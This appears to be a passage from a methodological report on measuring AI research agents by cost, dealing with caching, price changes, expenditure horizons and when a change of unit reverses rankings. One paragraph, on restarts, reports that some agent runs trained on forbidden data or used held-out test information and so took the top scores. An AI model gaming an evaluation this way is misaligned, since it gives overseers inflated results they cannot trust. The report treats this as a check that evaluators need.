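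GPU rates vary more. Brilliantov and colleagues give a range of $24 to $85 a day, or $1.00 to $3.54 an hour. At those rates, the 40 GPU-hours in a TasteVal run would cost $40 to $142 instead of $100, and the average Opus 5.5 run would cost $222 to $324 instead of $282.

A university team should use the price it pays. For a company that runs its own model, the right price depends on whether it has servers to spare. If it does, an extra million tokens costs it little more than the electricity. If its servers are full, every token its researchers use is one it can't sell, so the price its customers pay is closer to the real cost.

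### Caching

Changing the harness can change the inference bill several-fold without changing what the agent does. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to TasteVal's harness so that the Researcher, the model that chooses the experiments, made better use of its provider's cache. The Researcher's API costs fell about fivefold, and its measured performance stayed the same. On a chart that counted only the Researcher's inference costs, the curve would move left by a factor of about five.

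The 200-step run from the section on tokens, with 41.8 million input tokens (0.4 million of them new) and 0.3 million output tokens, shows where such savings come from. Besides Claude Opus 5.5's ordinary prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens, *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, lists $5 for writing input to the cache and $0.20 for reading it back. At those prices, and without any long-context surcharge, the run would cost:

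| | No cache | Working cache | Cache expired at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $167.20 | – | – |
| Cache writes | – | $2.04 | $209.00 |
| Cache reads | – | $8.28 | – |
| Output | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Total | $173.20 | $16.32 | $215.00 |

The last column matters particularly for research agents. At the listed price, the provider keeps the stored input for five minutes. If an agent waits an hour for a training job, the cache expires and the user pays to write the whole history to it again. If every step followed such a wait, caching would cost more than not caching. Two agents with the same token counts can therefore have very different bills if one runs two-minute experiments and the other hour-long ones.

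Some cost estimates ignore caching. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies the ordinary input price to all input because of uncertainty about how providers' caches work. This method would price the example run at $173 even if the actual bill were $16. An overestimate does little harm when setting aside money for a run, but it distorts comparisons between agents because it inflates costs most for those that reread a long history.

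Caching also makes list prices a poor guide to which model is cheaper to use. On TreasuryQA Bench, which does not involve machine-learning research, Gemini 4 Argon's input and output prices were half those of Opus 5.5, but an average attempt cost $2.45 with Argon and $1.56 with Opus. Argon read about 911,000 uncached input tokens per attempt, which cost about $1.82, while Opus read 3,000.

Other harness choices have smaller effects. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do all the work itself instead of directing a separate Coder, its API costs fell from $190 to $101 per run with almost the same result. Including $100 of GPU time in both cases, the total cost per run fell by about 30%.

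### Prices that change

The main objection to dollars is that prices reflect commercial policy as well as the resources a model uses. A provider can cut a price to win customers or raise it because its servers are full, and either change moves the model's curve even though the model is the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) notes that the price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release. On a chart of inference cost, that cut moves o3's curve left by a factor of five. If the budget also includes GPUs, the shift can be smaller. For example, a run that originally used $10 of inference and $10 of GPU time falls from $20 to $12, which moves the curve by a factor of only 1.7.

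The leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues use prices from 24 September 2025, which they have made easy to update, and publish each comparison in both dollars and tokens. For each they draw a Pareto frontier, which connects the agents that no other agent or mixture of agents outscores on the same or a smaller budget. Claude Opus 4.1, then priced at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one. A large enough price cut could put it on more of the dollar frontiers without any new runs.

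*AstaBench* (2025), a set of 11 benchmarks for scientific research assistants, instead applies one snapshot of a community-maintained price list to every agent, regardless of when the agent ran. If the snapshot changes, *AstaBench* recalculates all earlier costs from the logged usage. The costs reflect cache discounts but not discounts for batch processing or slower service.

Freezing prices prevents an agent from looking cheaper only because it was tested after a price cut. But frozen prices go out of date, and someone choosing an agent today needs current ones. Evaluators can serve both purposes by publishing the raw quantities with a dated price list. *BIABench* always reports token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost. *DISCERN* (2026), which tests agents on scientific work, stores its price data with its results. Its GLM-5.3 agent used 65.5 million input tokens and 9.8 million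 output tokens. At the prices listed on 7 September 2026, 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens, that comes to about 797 yuan. Converting this to dollars also requires a dated exchange rate.

For a research agent, the raw quantities should include tokens of new input, cache reads, cache writes and output, as well as reserved GPU-hours on a named chip. Recalculating the cost of old runs at new prices is still only approximate when the agent can see its balance, as in RSIGym, because with cheaper training the agent might have trained more, reasoned less and reached a different score. The exact model version also matters, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name.

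### The expenditure horizon

Money also allows a direct comparison between agents and people. The expenditure horizon, which METR proposed in July 2026, is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is better value, and above it the human is. If a human needs *c* dollars for each 1% gain, the horizon *h* is the solution of

*S*(*h*) = *h*/*c*

where *S*(*h*) is the agent's percentage gain after spending *h*.

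METR estimated the cost of human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. It first interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and cut training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR then used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

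The true cost could be much higher, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. METR also left out the contributors' GPU costs, but these matter less. Each contributor spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or roughly $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour.

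METR started six models from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 on inference and experiments over five days. To rule out lucky readings, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

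Most of the money went to experiments. Running fewer would have made the agents cheaper, but METR doubts that this would change the horizons much. The agents' curves rise early and then flatten, and moving a flat curve to the left barely changes the point where it crosses the human line.

The assumed cost of human progress matters far more. METR recalculated the horizons of its two strongest models under three assumptions. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the agent's gain at the crossing:

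| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 gain | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold increase in the assumed cost lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The order of the models also changes, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead at the lowest assumed cost. METR argues that the gain at the crossing depends less on the assumption than the horizon does. This holds between $2,500 and $10,000, where Opus's gain barely changes, but the gain rises elevenfold between $1,000 and $2,500. The $14,400 figure is well above the $10,000 limit for a run, so it depends on how Opus's curve is extrapolated.

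These horizons count every improvement that survived the reruns. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and considered some of the others too closely fitted to the contest. Counting only the acceptable changes would shorten both horizons. Earlier AI contributions can also shorten them, because other agents may already have found the easiest improvements. An AI produced at least one record before number 78.

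### Why METR prefers money to time

A laboratory deciding between researchers and agents pays for both, and for their experiments, from the same budget, so METR considers money more informative than hours. A horizon in dollars can be converted into working time, but the result is hard to interpret. At $150 an hour, a $3,300 horizon converts to 22 hours of work. If 80% of the agent's spending went on experiments, almost 18 of those hours represent GPU rental.

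METR also describes the cost saving, which is the most money a team can save by using the agent first and then switching to people. Suppose an agent gains 1.2% for $500 and then stops improving. A human would need $3,000 for the same gain, so the team saves $2,500 by switching at that point. The expenditure horizon here is $3,000. METR thinks the cost saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

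The horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. METR expected that at some point they no longer would, and on some tasks this may already have happened. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against total spending on four TasteVal tasks, and Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts at lower cost throughout the range they observed. Because the curves never crossed, Jaffe and Sherburn describe its horizon as not well-defined. The average expert run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much as the average run by Opus 5.5. METR suggests reporting an agent's returns directly once it leads at every budget, for example in dollars per 1% gain.

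### The price of an hour

METR's wage of $150 an hour equals a salary of $300,000 a year, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn use $119 an hour, the average pay of their experts. At that rate, the 16 hours of work for a 1% gain on NanoGPT would cost about $1,900. Opus 4.8's horizon would then fall from $3,300 to at most about $2,500, since its gain at a smaller budget can't be more than 1.32%.

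The higher wage would make less difference to the TasteVal comparison, where the agent would be far cheaper either way. If the experts' mean time equaled their median of 67 hours, paying them $150 an hour would raise the cost of a run from $9,123 to about $11,200, or from 32 to 40 times Opus 5.5's cost. On NanoGPT, the uncertainty about hours matters more than the wage, because adding the 500 hours of background thinking would more than double that contributor's time per record, while the two wages differ by only about a quarter.

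### Cost as a fraction of human cost

Agents can cost more to run because they have become less efficient or because they are doing bigger jobs. To distinguish the two, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed plotting performance against cost as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. Suppose an older model completes two-hour tasks for $10, a newer one completes eight-hour tasks for $40, and people charge $100 an hour. The newer model costs four times as much per task, but both models cost 5% as much as a person.

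On Greenblatt's chart, the vertical axis is the length of task a model can complete. A new model that handles longer tasks at the same 5% of human cost moves the curve up. If it can handle them only at 50%, much of the gain comes from heavier spending, which can't rise much further before people become cheaper. A plain dollar axis doesn't distinguish these two cases.

The expenditure horizon is the point where an agent's spending reaches 100% of what the same gain would cost in human work. If a human needs $2,500 for each 1% gain on NanoGPT, a 1.5% gain would cost $3,750 in human work. An agent that spent $1,000 on that gain would have spent 27% of the human cost, and one that spent $10,000 would have spent 267%.

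The fraction makes it easier to combine tasks of different sizes, but it requires an estimate of human cost for every task, which depends on uncertain hours and wages. The two costs must also be for equal results. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5's average run cost 3.1% as much as an expert's, or about 2.5% with the higher wage, but these figures compare whole attempts that ended with different scores. On tasks where Opus 5.5 did better than the experts, the cost of matching their result would be an even smaller fraction.

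## When changing the unit changes the ranking

Two agents can swap ranks when an evaluator plots the same runs against dollars instead of hours. Their scores stay the same, but each agent's curve moves sideways by an amount that depends on its burn rate. The condition for a swap follows in a few lines from the definition of the score-at-budget curve alone.

### How a change of unit moves the curves

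Suppose that agent A always costs *r*_A dollars an hour and agent B always costs *r*_B. If A reaches a score after *h* hours, it has spent *d* = *h* × *r*_A dollars by then. On a logarithmic axis, the multiplication becomes an addition:

log *d* = log *h* + log *r*_A

Every point on A's curve therefore moves by log *r*_A, so the curve keeps its shape. B's curve moves by log *r*_B. If the burn rates are equal, both curves move by the same distance and the agents' ranking stays the same at every budget.

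If the burn rates differ, the gap between the curves changes. Suppose that B reaches some score in *h* hours and A needs *L* × *h* hours, so B's horizontal lead is *L*. In dollars, B needs *h* × *r*_B and A needs *L* × *h* × *r*_A. B's lead in dollars is the ratio of the two:

*L* × *r*_A / *r*_B

B, the leader in hours, is still ahead in dollars if this is greater than 1, which means that its horizontal lead *L* has to be greater than *r*_B / *r*_A, the ratio of its burn rate to A's. An agent that is faster and cheaper per hour always stays ahead. The same condition applies to any other pair of units, with tokens per hour or dollars per GPU-hour as the burn rate.

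The horizontal lead can vary along the curve, so the condition has to hold at each score. Suppose B costs four times as much per hour as A, and needs an eighth of A's time to reach 0.50 and half of A's time to reach 0.70. B is ahead at both scores in hours, but the curves cross in dollars because B spends half as much as A to reach 0.50 and twice as much to reach 0.70.

### A worked example

Suppose that the agents' scores after *h* hours are

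*S*_A(*h*) = 0.40 + 0.10 log₂ *h*

*S*_B(*h*) = 0.50 + 0.10 log₂ *h*

Each doubling of the time adds 0.10 to either score. B's score is always 0.10 higher than A's, which equals the gain from one doubling, so B reaches any given score in half the time and has a horizontal lead of 2. At 8 hours, B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.70.

Inference costs $6 an hour for A and $24 an hour for B. B's hourly cost is four times A's, which is more than its twofold lead in time, so A is ahead in dollars. A budget of $48 pays for 8 hours of A, which scores 0.70, but only 2 hours of B, which scores 0.60.

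If each agent also holds eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, both burn rates rise by $20 an hour, to $26 and $44. Their ratio falls to 1.69, below B's lead of 2, so B is ahead again. With $208, A works for 8 hours and scores 0.70, while B works for about 4.7 hours and scores 0.72.

| Budget unit | A uses per hour | B uses per hour | Ratio | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Reserved GPU-hours | 8 | 8 | 1 | B |
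| Dollars, inference only | $6 | $24 | 4 | A |
| Dollars, inference and GPUs | $26 | $44 | 1.69 | B |

Adding the same hourly charge to both agents brings the ratio of their burn rates closer to 1. The agents break even when the added charge *x* satisfies (24 + *x*) / (6 + *x*) = 2, so *x* = $12 an hour, which is the price of 4.8 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour. If the number of GPUs doesn't affect the scores, A is the better choice in dollars for a team that rents up to four GPUs, and B is better for a team that rents five or more. Two evaluators can publish opposite rankings from the same logs if only one of them includes the cost of the GPUs.

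For a given score gap, flatter curves also make a reversal less likely. If each doubling of time added only 0.02, a gap of 0.10 would be worth five doublings. B's horizontal lead would then be a factor of 32, and a burn-rate ratio of 4 would be far too small to reverse the order. If A levels off permanently at a score that B can exceed, B is ahead in every unit once the budget is large enough. Reversals are most likely between agents with similar scores that are still rising quickly.

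### TasteVal in GPU-hours and dollars

For four of TasteVal's eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the same runs against both GPU-hours and total spending. The charts show the best human attempt on each task and the median of six runs for each of four models, including Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 beats the experts at lower cost on all four tasks.

The averages over TasteVal's whole set of tasks allow a rough check of other pairs. Almost every run uses its full 40 GPU-hours, so a run's cost divided by 40 is its burn rate in dollars per GPU-hour. This is about $7.05 for Opus 5.5, whose runs cost $282, and $7.25 for Opus 4.8, whose runs cost $190 in inference and $100 in GPU time. For the experts it is $228. The condition then gives these results:

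| Leader in GPU-hours | Rival | Leader's horizontal lead | Leader's burn rate divided by rival's | Leader in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Best experts | 2.30 | 0.03 | Opus 5.5 |
| Best experts | Opus 4.8 | 1.19 | 31 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.97 | Opus 5.5 |
| Opus 5.0 with forced extra reasoning | Opus 5.0 | 1.38 | 1.53 | Opus 5.0 |
| Opus 4.8 with a separate Coder | Opus 4.8 alone | 1.05 | 1.44 | Opus 4.8 alone |

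The order changes in three of the five pairs. Opus 4.8's lead over the experts in dollars is secure. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the experts' lead in GPU-hours would be 2.2, far below 31. The burn rate uses the average cost of all expert runs, while the scores come from the best attempt on each task, but no plausible difference between the two would close a gap that large. The experts' lead in GPU-hours is less certain, because the interval also includes a lead for Opus 4.8.

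The other two reversals are much weaker evidence. For each, the confidence interval for the horizontal lead contains both 1 and the burn-rate ratio, so the order is uncertain in GPU-hours and in dollars. The two Opus models with nearly equal burn rates keep their order, as expected.

A model can be far behind human experts in GPU-hours and still be ahead in dollars. If a model run costs $290 and an expert run costs $9,123, any model with a compute multiplier above 290/9,123, or about 0.03, reaches its final score more cheaply than the experts do. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so it would be ahead in dollars if its runs cost $290. However, the comparison applies only up to the model's final score. o1 achieved 22% of the experts' improvement over a deliberately weak solution, and the experts lead at any budget that takes them past that point.

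### Two resources at common prices

A dollar total depends on prices, but it is sometimes possible to rank agents by cost without knowing them. Suppose that reaching a certain score takes an agent *x* million tokens and *y* GPU-hours. If every agent pays *p* per million tokens and *q* per GPU-hour, the cost is

*C* = *px* + *qy*

An agent that needs less of both resources to reach a given score costs less at any prices. If this holds at every score, the agent scores higher at every dollar budget.

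If A needs fewer tokens and B needs fewer GPU-hours, the order depends on the relative price of the two. The costs are equal when

*q* / *p* = (*x*_B − *x*_A) / (*y*_A − *y*_B)

Suppose that A needs 4 million tokens and 30 GPU-hours, while B needs 12 million tokens and 10 GPU-hours. The right-hand side is 8/20, or 0.4, so the agents cost the same when a GPU-hour has the same price as 0.4 million tokens. If GPU-hours are more expensive than that, B is cheaper. With GPU-hours at $2.50, the costs are:

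| Price per million tokens | A's cost | B's cost | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $83 | $49 | B |
| $6.25 | $100 | $100 | neither |
| $10.00 | $115 | $145 | A |

If an evaluator publishes the break-even ratio, each reader can work out which agent is cheaper at their own prices, including prices set after the runs.

The result extends to any number of resources, such as different kinds of token. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), which does not study AI research, covers 1,755 runs in three harnesses. It weights tokens by price, counting an output token as 4, a new input token as 1 and a token read from the cache as 0.1. On this count, Claude Code is by far the most expensive harness, followed by OpenHands and then OpenCode, and the paper describes this order as independent of the exact weights. The order holds for every possible set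 of weights only if Claude Code uses at least as many tokens of each kind as OpenHands, and OpenHands at least as many as OpenCode. If Claude Code used more output tokens but fewer cache reads than OpenHands, a high enough price for cache reads would reverse their order.

### When each model has its own token price

An agent that needs less of every resource than another is certain to cost less only if both pay the same prices. Agents usually pay the same price for GPU-hours but not for tokens, because each model has its own token price. Suppose that A needs 4 million tokens and 10 GPU-hours, and B needs 12 million tokens and 12 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $2.50, A's model costs $15 per million tokens, and B's costs $1 per million, then A's total is $85 and B's is $42.

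Tests of computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary desktop programs, show how far tokens and dollars can diverge. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, ran several models in one harness on four tasks on a real Mac, such as filling in a PDF form and comparing hotels. These are the averages for five of them:

| Model | Tasks completed | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
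| GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 4 | 12,900 | $18.29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 4 | 31,900 | $0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 4 | 42,300 | $17.12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 of 4 | 73,400 | $1.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2 of 4 | 75,700 | $0.12 |

Astra wrote the fewest tokens and cost the most, and Qwen3.8-Flash wrote the most tokens and cost the least. Different token prices explain only part of this. Even at $100 per million tokens, Astra's 12,900 output tokens would have cost $1.29, so most of its bill must have been for input, which the token column leaves out. The models also completed different numbers of tasks, so the costs are not for equal results.

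Like price, speed differs between models, and evaluators can correct for it in the same way. When *cua-speedrun* assigns every model the same speed of 100 tokens per second, Astra is faster than Claude Opus because it writes fewer tokens per task (1,579 versus 1,795). But assigning every model the same token price would be a poor correction for cost, because users have to pay the actual price.

### Nine times the tokens for twice the money

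*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) reports research agents' use of several resources on the same runs. The study ran seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks. All the models used Claude Code as the harness, so the differences in burn rate come from the models or their providers. Scores range from 0 to 1, and resource figures are averages per run. Dashes mark values that the paper gives only in charts.

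| Model | Average score | Best of three | Inference cost | Minutes | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | $89.90 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | $33.00 | – | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | $16.50 | 70 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | – | 66 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | – | – | – |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | $3.90 | – | – |
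| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | $4.30 | – | – |

GLM-5.2 used about nine times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but cost only twice as much, because GPT-5.5's average price per token was 4.6 times as high ($5.16 per million, compared with about $1.12). Cutting GLM-5.2's price by just over half would have made it the cheaper model, with the same runs and the same scores.

The factor of two is uncertain because Li and colleagues ignored cache discounts. Which model scores higher also depends on the measure, since GLM-5.2 has the higher average and GPT-5.5 has the higher best-of-three score.

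Like the RSIGym totals, the figures in the table are averages of what the agents spent, not points on score-at-budget curves. They don't show what Opus 4.7 would have scored on a budget of $16.50, GPT-5.5's average. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for little more than an hour on average, although every task allowed at least two hours and the instructions told agents to make full use of the time.

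Other measurements from the same runs give some idea of the early part of the curves. The agents saved a version of their work after each round of changes, and Li and colleagues scored these versions. GPT-5.5 had about 10 scored versions per run, or one every 7 minutes, while Gemini had only 2.5 in almost the same time, or one every 26 minutes.

Gemini's first version typically reached 84% of the run's best score, and GPT-5.5's reached 45%. Multiplying these percentages by each model's average best score gives about 0.56 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-5.5 after one version. Gemini would start with a large lead on a chart with versions on the horizontal axis. On a time axis, GPT-5.5 might already be on its third or fourth version when Gemini finished its first, so the early gap would probably be smaller and could even be reversed.

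### When burn rates vary between runs

The condition for a swap assumes that each agent has one fixed burn rate. If an agent's rate varies, relabeling the axis is not enough to convert its average curve from hours to dollars.

Suppose that agent C has two runs, and in each the score jumps from 0 to 0.60 after exactly four hours. One run costs $5 an hour and the other $15. The average curve in hours jumps to 0.60 at four hours, and the average burn rate is $10 an hour, so relabelling the axis would put the jump at $40. In fact, one run reaches 0.60 at $20 and the other at $60:

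| Budget | Score from the relabelled curve | Average score of the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| $50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| $70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose agent D has two runs with the same scores as C's, but both cost $10 an hour. C and D have identical curves in hours and identical average burn rates. Yet C leads by 0.30 to 0 with a budget of $30, and D leads by 0.60 to 0.30 with a budget of $50. To rank the agents at a dollar budget, an evaluator has to convert each run's hours to dollars using that run's spending log before averaging the scores.

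The error has a predictable direction if success is related to how much of the budget a run uses. If successful runs use more, perhaps because the agent reasoned more, the relabelled curve is too high at small budgets. If the runs that use more are those in which the agent got stuck, the curve is too low.

Burn rates can also change during a run, for example as an agent's history grows and each call costs more. This doesn't affect the ranking if both agents have spent the same amount at every point in time, but it does if one spends most of its money early and the other late.

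A conversion from time to steps made at one time limit may also fail at another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the longest limit was four times the shortest, but the median number of steps rose only from 25 to 36 for the smallest Qwen model and from 18 to 24 for the two larger ones. Multiplying the steps at the shortest limit by four would give 100 and 72. Many runs probably ended well before the longest limit.

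### Money and time curves for computer use

Zhou and colleagues also plotted curves against both money and time, using runs of eight models on 82 tasks from OSWorld-v2, a computer-use benchmark. These are desktop tasks, and agents that train models would spend money at different rates.

As the money budget grows, the leading model changes from Qwen3.8-Flash to GLM-5.3-Flash, then to Gemini 3.8 Flash and finally to GPT-6 Astra. On the time axis, Astra leads at most limits. A comparison of the first and last of these models shows why the two charts differ:

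| | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Final score (of 100) | 75.7 | 60.5 |
| Steps per task | 33.5 | 86.2 |
| Output tokens per task | 31,900 | 159,600 |
| Cost per task | $15.26 | $0.38 |

Astra reached a higher score than Qwen in fewer than half as many steps and with a fifth of the output tokens. But each Astra step cost about $0.46, roughly 100 times as much as a Qwen step. To reach Qwen's final score for less money, Astra would have needed about a hundredth as many steps as Qwen took, which is less than one step.

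The runs had no money limit. Zhou and colleagues applied each limit afterwards, keeping a run's final score if its total cost was within the limit and counting it as zero otherwise. This is stricter than using the best-so-far score, because an agent gets no credit for a task it had half finished when it reached the limit. An agent that knew its limit might also have spent less. Both effects may put expensive models at a disadvantage on small budgets. If so, Astra would take the lead at a lower budget than it does in the chart.

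The horizontal axis of the money chart shows average spending per run, not the limit, so two agents with the same limit can appear at different places on it. Suppose the limit is $1, and half of an agent's runs finish for $0.40 while the other half would have cost $5. The second half stop at $1, so the agent spends $0.70 on average and its score appears there. An agent whose runs all go over the limit would appear at $1.

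The time chart is weaker evidence than the money chart, because Zhou and colleagues did not control rate limits, provider queues or the number of tests running at once. They describe the time curves as exploratory. FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?*, which compares web-research agents, has a similar warning about rate limits. In that comparison, Claude 4.6 Opus at low effort is among the best choices for both cost and speed, with 53.1% accuracy for $0.24 in about 130 seconds. Users of that agent would choose low effort whether they budgeted in money or time, unless they wanted the extra 1.9 points of accuracy that high effort brings for $0.55 and about six minutes.

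Changing the unit can also move the point where two curves cross without changing which agent leads at either end. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gives agents up to an hour for each scientific programming task. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook it at about 31 minutes. Based on average cost and time per task, Astra spent about $23 an hour ($3.56 in 9.4 minutes) and Fable about $28 ($7.90 in 16.8 minutes).

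At these rates, 31 minutes of work costs about $12 with Astra and $15 with Fable. Astra's curve is almost flat by then, since it gained only two points between 20 and 60 minutes, so the curves should cross at roughly $15, with Astra ahead below that budget and Fable ahead above it. The estimate is rough because the rates are averages over all tasks, while the crossing depends on the long ones. Fable writes output tokens about 3.4 times as fast as Astra, a much larger gap than in cost. In 31 minutes, Fable would write around 158,000 tokens and Astra 46,000, so a token limit between those two figures would favour Astra even though the two are level at 31 minutes.

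## Matching budgets between long runs and short runs

Suppose that agents A and B may each work on a task for 24 hours. A uses the whole day and scores 0.35 after one hour and 0.65 at the end. B decides after one hour that it has finished, with an average score of 0.50. The two runs differ in hours, tokens and dollars, and an evaluator has at least four ways to make them comparable:

| Method | A's score | B's score | Question it answers |
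|---|---|---|---|
| Carry B's last score forward to hour 24 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Which agent does better if each decides when to stop? |
| Prompt B to continue until hour 24 | 0.65 | 0.58 | Which agent does better if it has to work all day? |
| Restart B 23 times and keep the best result | 0.65 | 0.69 | Which agent gives the best result for 24 hours of agent time? |
| Cut A short after one hour | 0.35 | 0.50 | Which agent is ahead after one hour? |

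The 0.58 is an assumed score for B if it kept running. The 0.69 is based on the assumption that B's one-hour scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the best of 24 runs averages 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the best of 24 would average 0.60 and A would be ahead. Each agent leads under two of the four methods, so a report should state which method it used as well as the 24-hour budget, because the choice can change the ranking.

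### Stopping early and starting again

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten agents train the same base model into an assistant. Each agent could use up to 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of credit for calls to its own model within 144 hours. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours and $7, when its assistant had correctly answered 59 of the 60 questions on the agent's own test.

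The number of short Gemini runs that would use up the full budget depends on the budget unit. Twelve runs, one after another, would fill the 144 hours, while it would take about 42 to use up the credit and about 52 to use up the GPU-hours. An evaluator who reports a best-of-*k* score for an agent that stops early therefore has to choose a budget unit before choosing *k*.

Prompting an agent to continue avoids this choice. In three examples that Hu and colleagues picked from Infrathon, agents declared they had finished, were prompted to continue, and then improved their scores by 7.3%, 14.0% and 24.8%. Because the examples were picked, they show that an agent can stop too soon but not how much prompting helps on average. Extra time can also be wasted. In RSI Arena, GPT-6 Astra submitted its final model at hour 43 and Muse Spark 1.3 at hour 56, but both kept training for days afterwards.

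The best evidence on restarts comes from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), in which agents improve the training code of a small model that predicts flight delays. The main study pairs each of three harnesses with each of two language models and runs all six pairings 52 times under the same settings. The score is the AUC on a million flights that the agents never see.

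Keeping the best of three runs raised the median score by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. For comparison, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107. The first few restarts therefore provide most of the benefit, largely by protecting against an unlucky run.

Restarts also give an agent more chances to break the rules. Ten of the 312 runs trained on forbidden data or used forbidden information from the flights they were scoring, and those ten included the seven highest scores in the study. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs before picking the best. Any best-of-*k* comparison needs the same check, because otherwise the top-scoring run is more likely to be one that cheated as *k* grows.

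On the flight task, choosing the best run by its score on a separate evaluation set of 100,000 flights gave almost the same result as choosing by its score on the hidden flights. Brilliantov and colleagues lost several percentile places when they chose runs with a separate evaluation set on data-science competitions, so restarts are worth less when the available test is small or noisy. Even with a good test, the gain from choosing the best run may not last. On flights from the following year, the advantage of keeping the best of three runs shrank from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

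### Sixteen hours, divided three ways

An evaluator with 16 hours of agent time can pay for one 16-hour run, four 4-hour runs or sixteen 1-hour runs. If each run holds one GPU and uses half a million tokens an hour, the totals are:

| Division | GPU-hours | Tokens (millions) | Elapsed time, one after another | Elapsed time, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 hours | 16 | 8 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
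| 4 × 4 hours | 16 | 8 | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 × 1 hour | 16 | 8 | 16 hours | 1 hour |

The three divisions use the same number of GPU-hours and tokens, but their elapsed times differ if the shorter runs happen in parallel, which requires 4 or 16 GPUs at once.

Which division gives the highest score depends on how much a run gains from more time and how much runs differ by chance. Suppose that a 16-hour run scores *m* on average, each halving of the time costs *g*, and scores at every length follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The best of four runs averages 1.03*σ* above the mean and the best of sixteen averages 1.77*σ* above it, so the expected results are

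1 × 16: *m*

4 × 4: *m* − 2*g* + 1.03*σ*

16 × 1: *m* − 4*g* + 1.77*σ*

The single long run is best if *g* is more than about 0.51*σ*, and the sixteen short runs are best if *g* is less than about 0.37*σ*. Four runs are best only in the narrow range between. Dividing the budget therefore helps when scores vary a lot between runs relative to how much they improve with more time. It works badly on tasks with a slow start, because a one-hour run scores nothing if the first valid attempt takes four hours, as it did on average on one ResearchGym task.

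Token totals match only if long and short runs use tokens at the same rate. An agent that rereads its full history at every step uses more tokens per step as the run gets longer. In the example from the section on tokens, a 200-step run read 41.8 million input tokens, while four 50-step runs would read 11.8 million in total. With summaries, the long run would read 14.3 million and the short runs would still read 11.8 million. An evaluator who matches total tokens instead of hours would therefore allow the short runs more steps, especially in a harness without summaries.

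### Long and short runs in Infrathon

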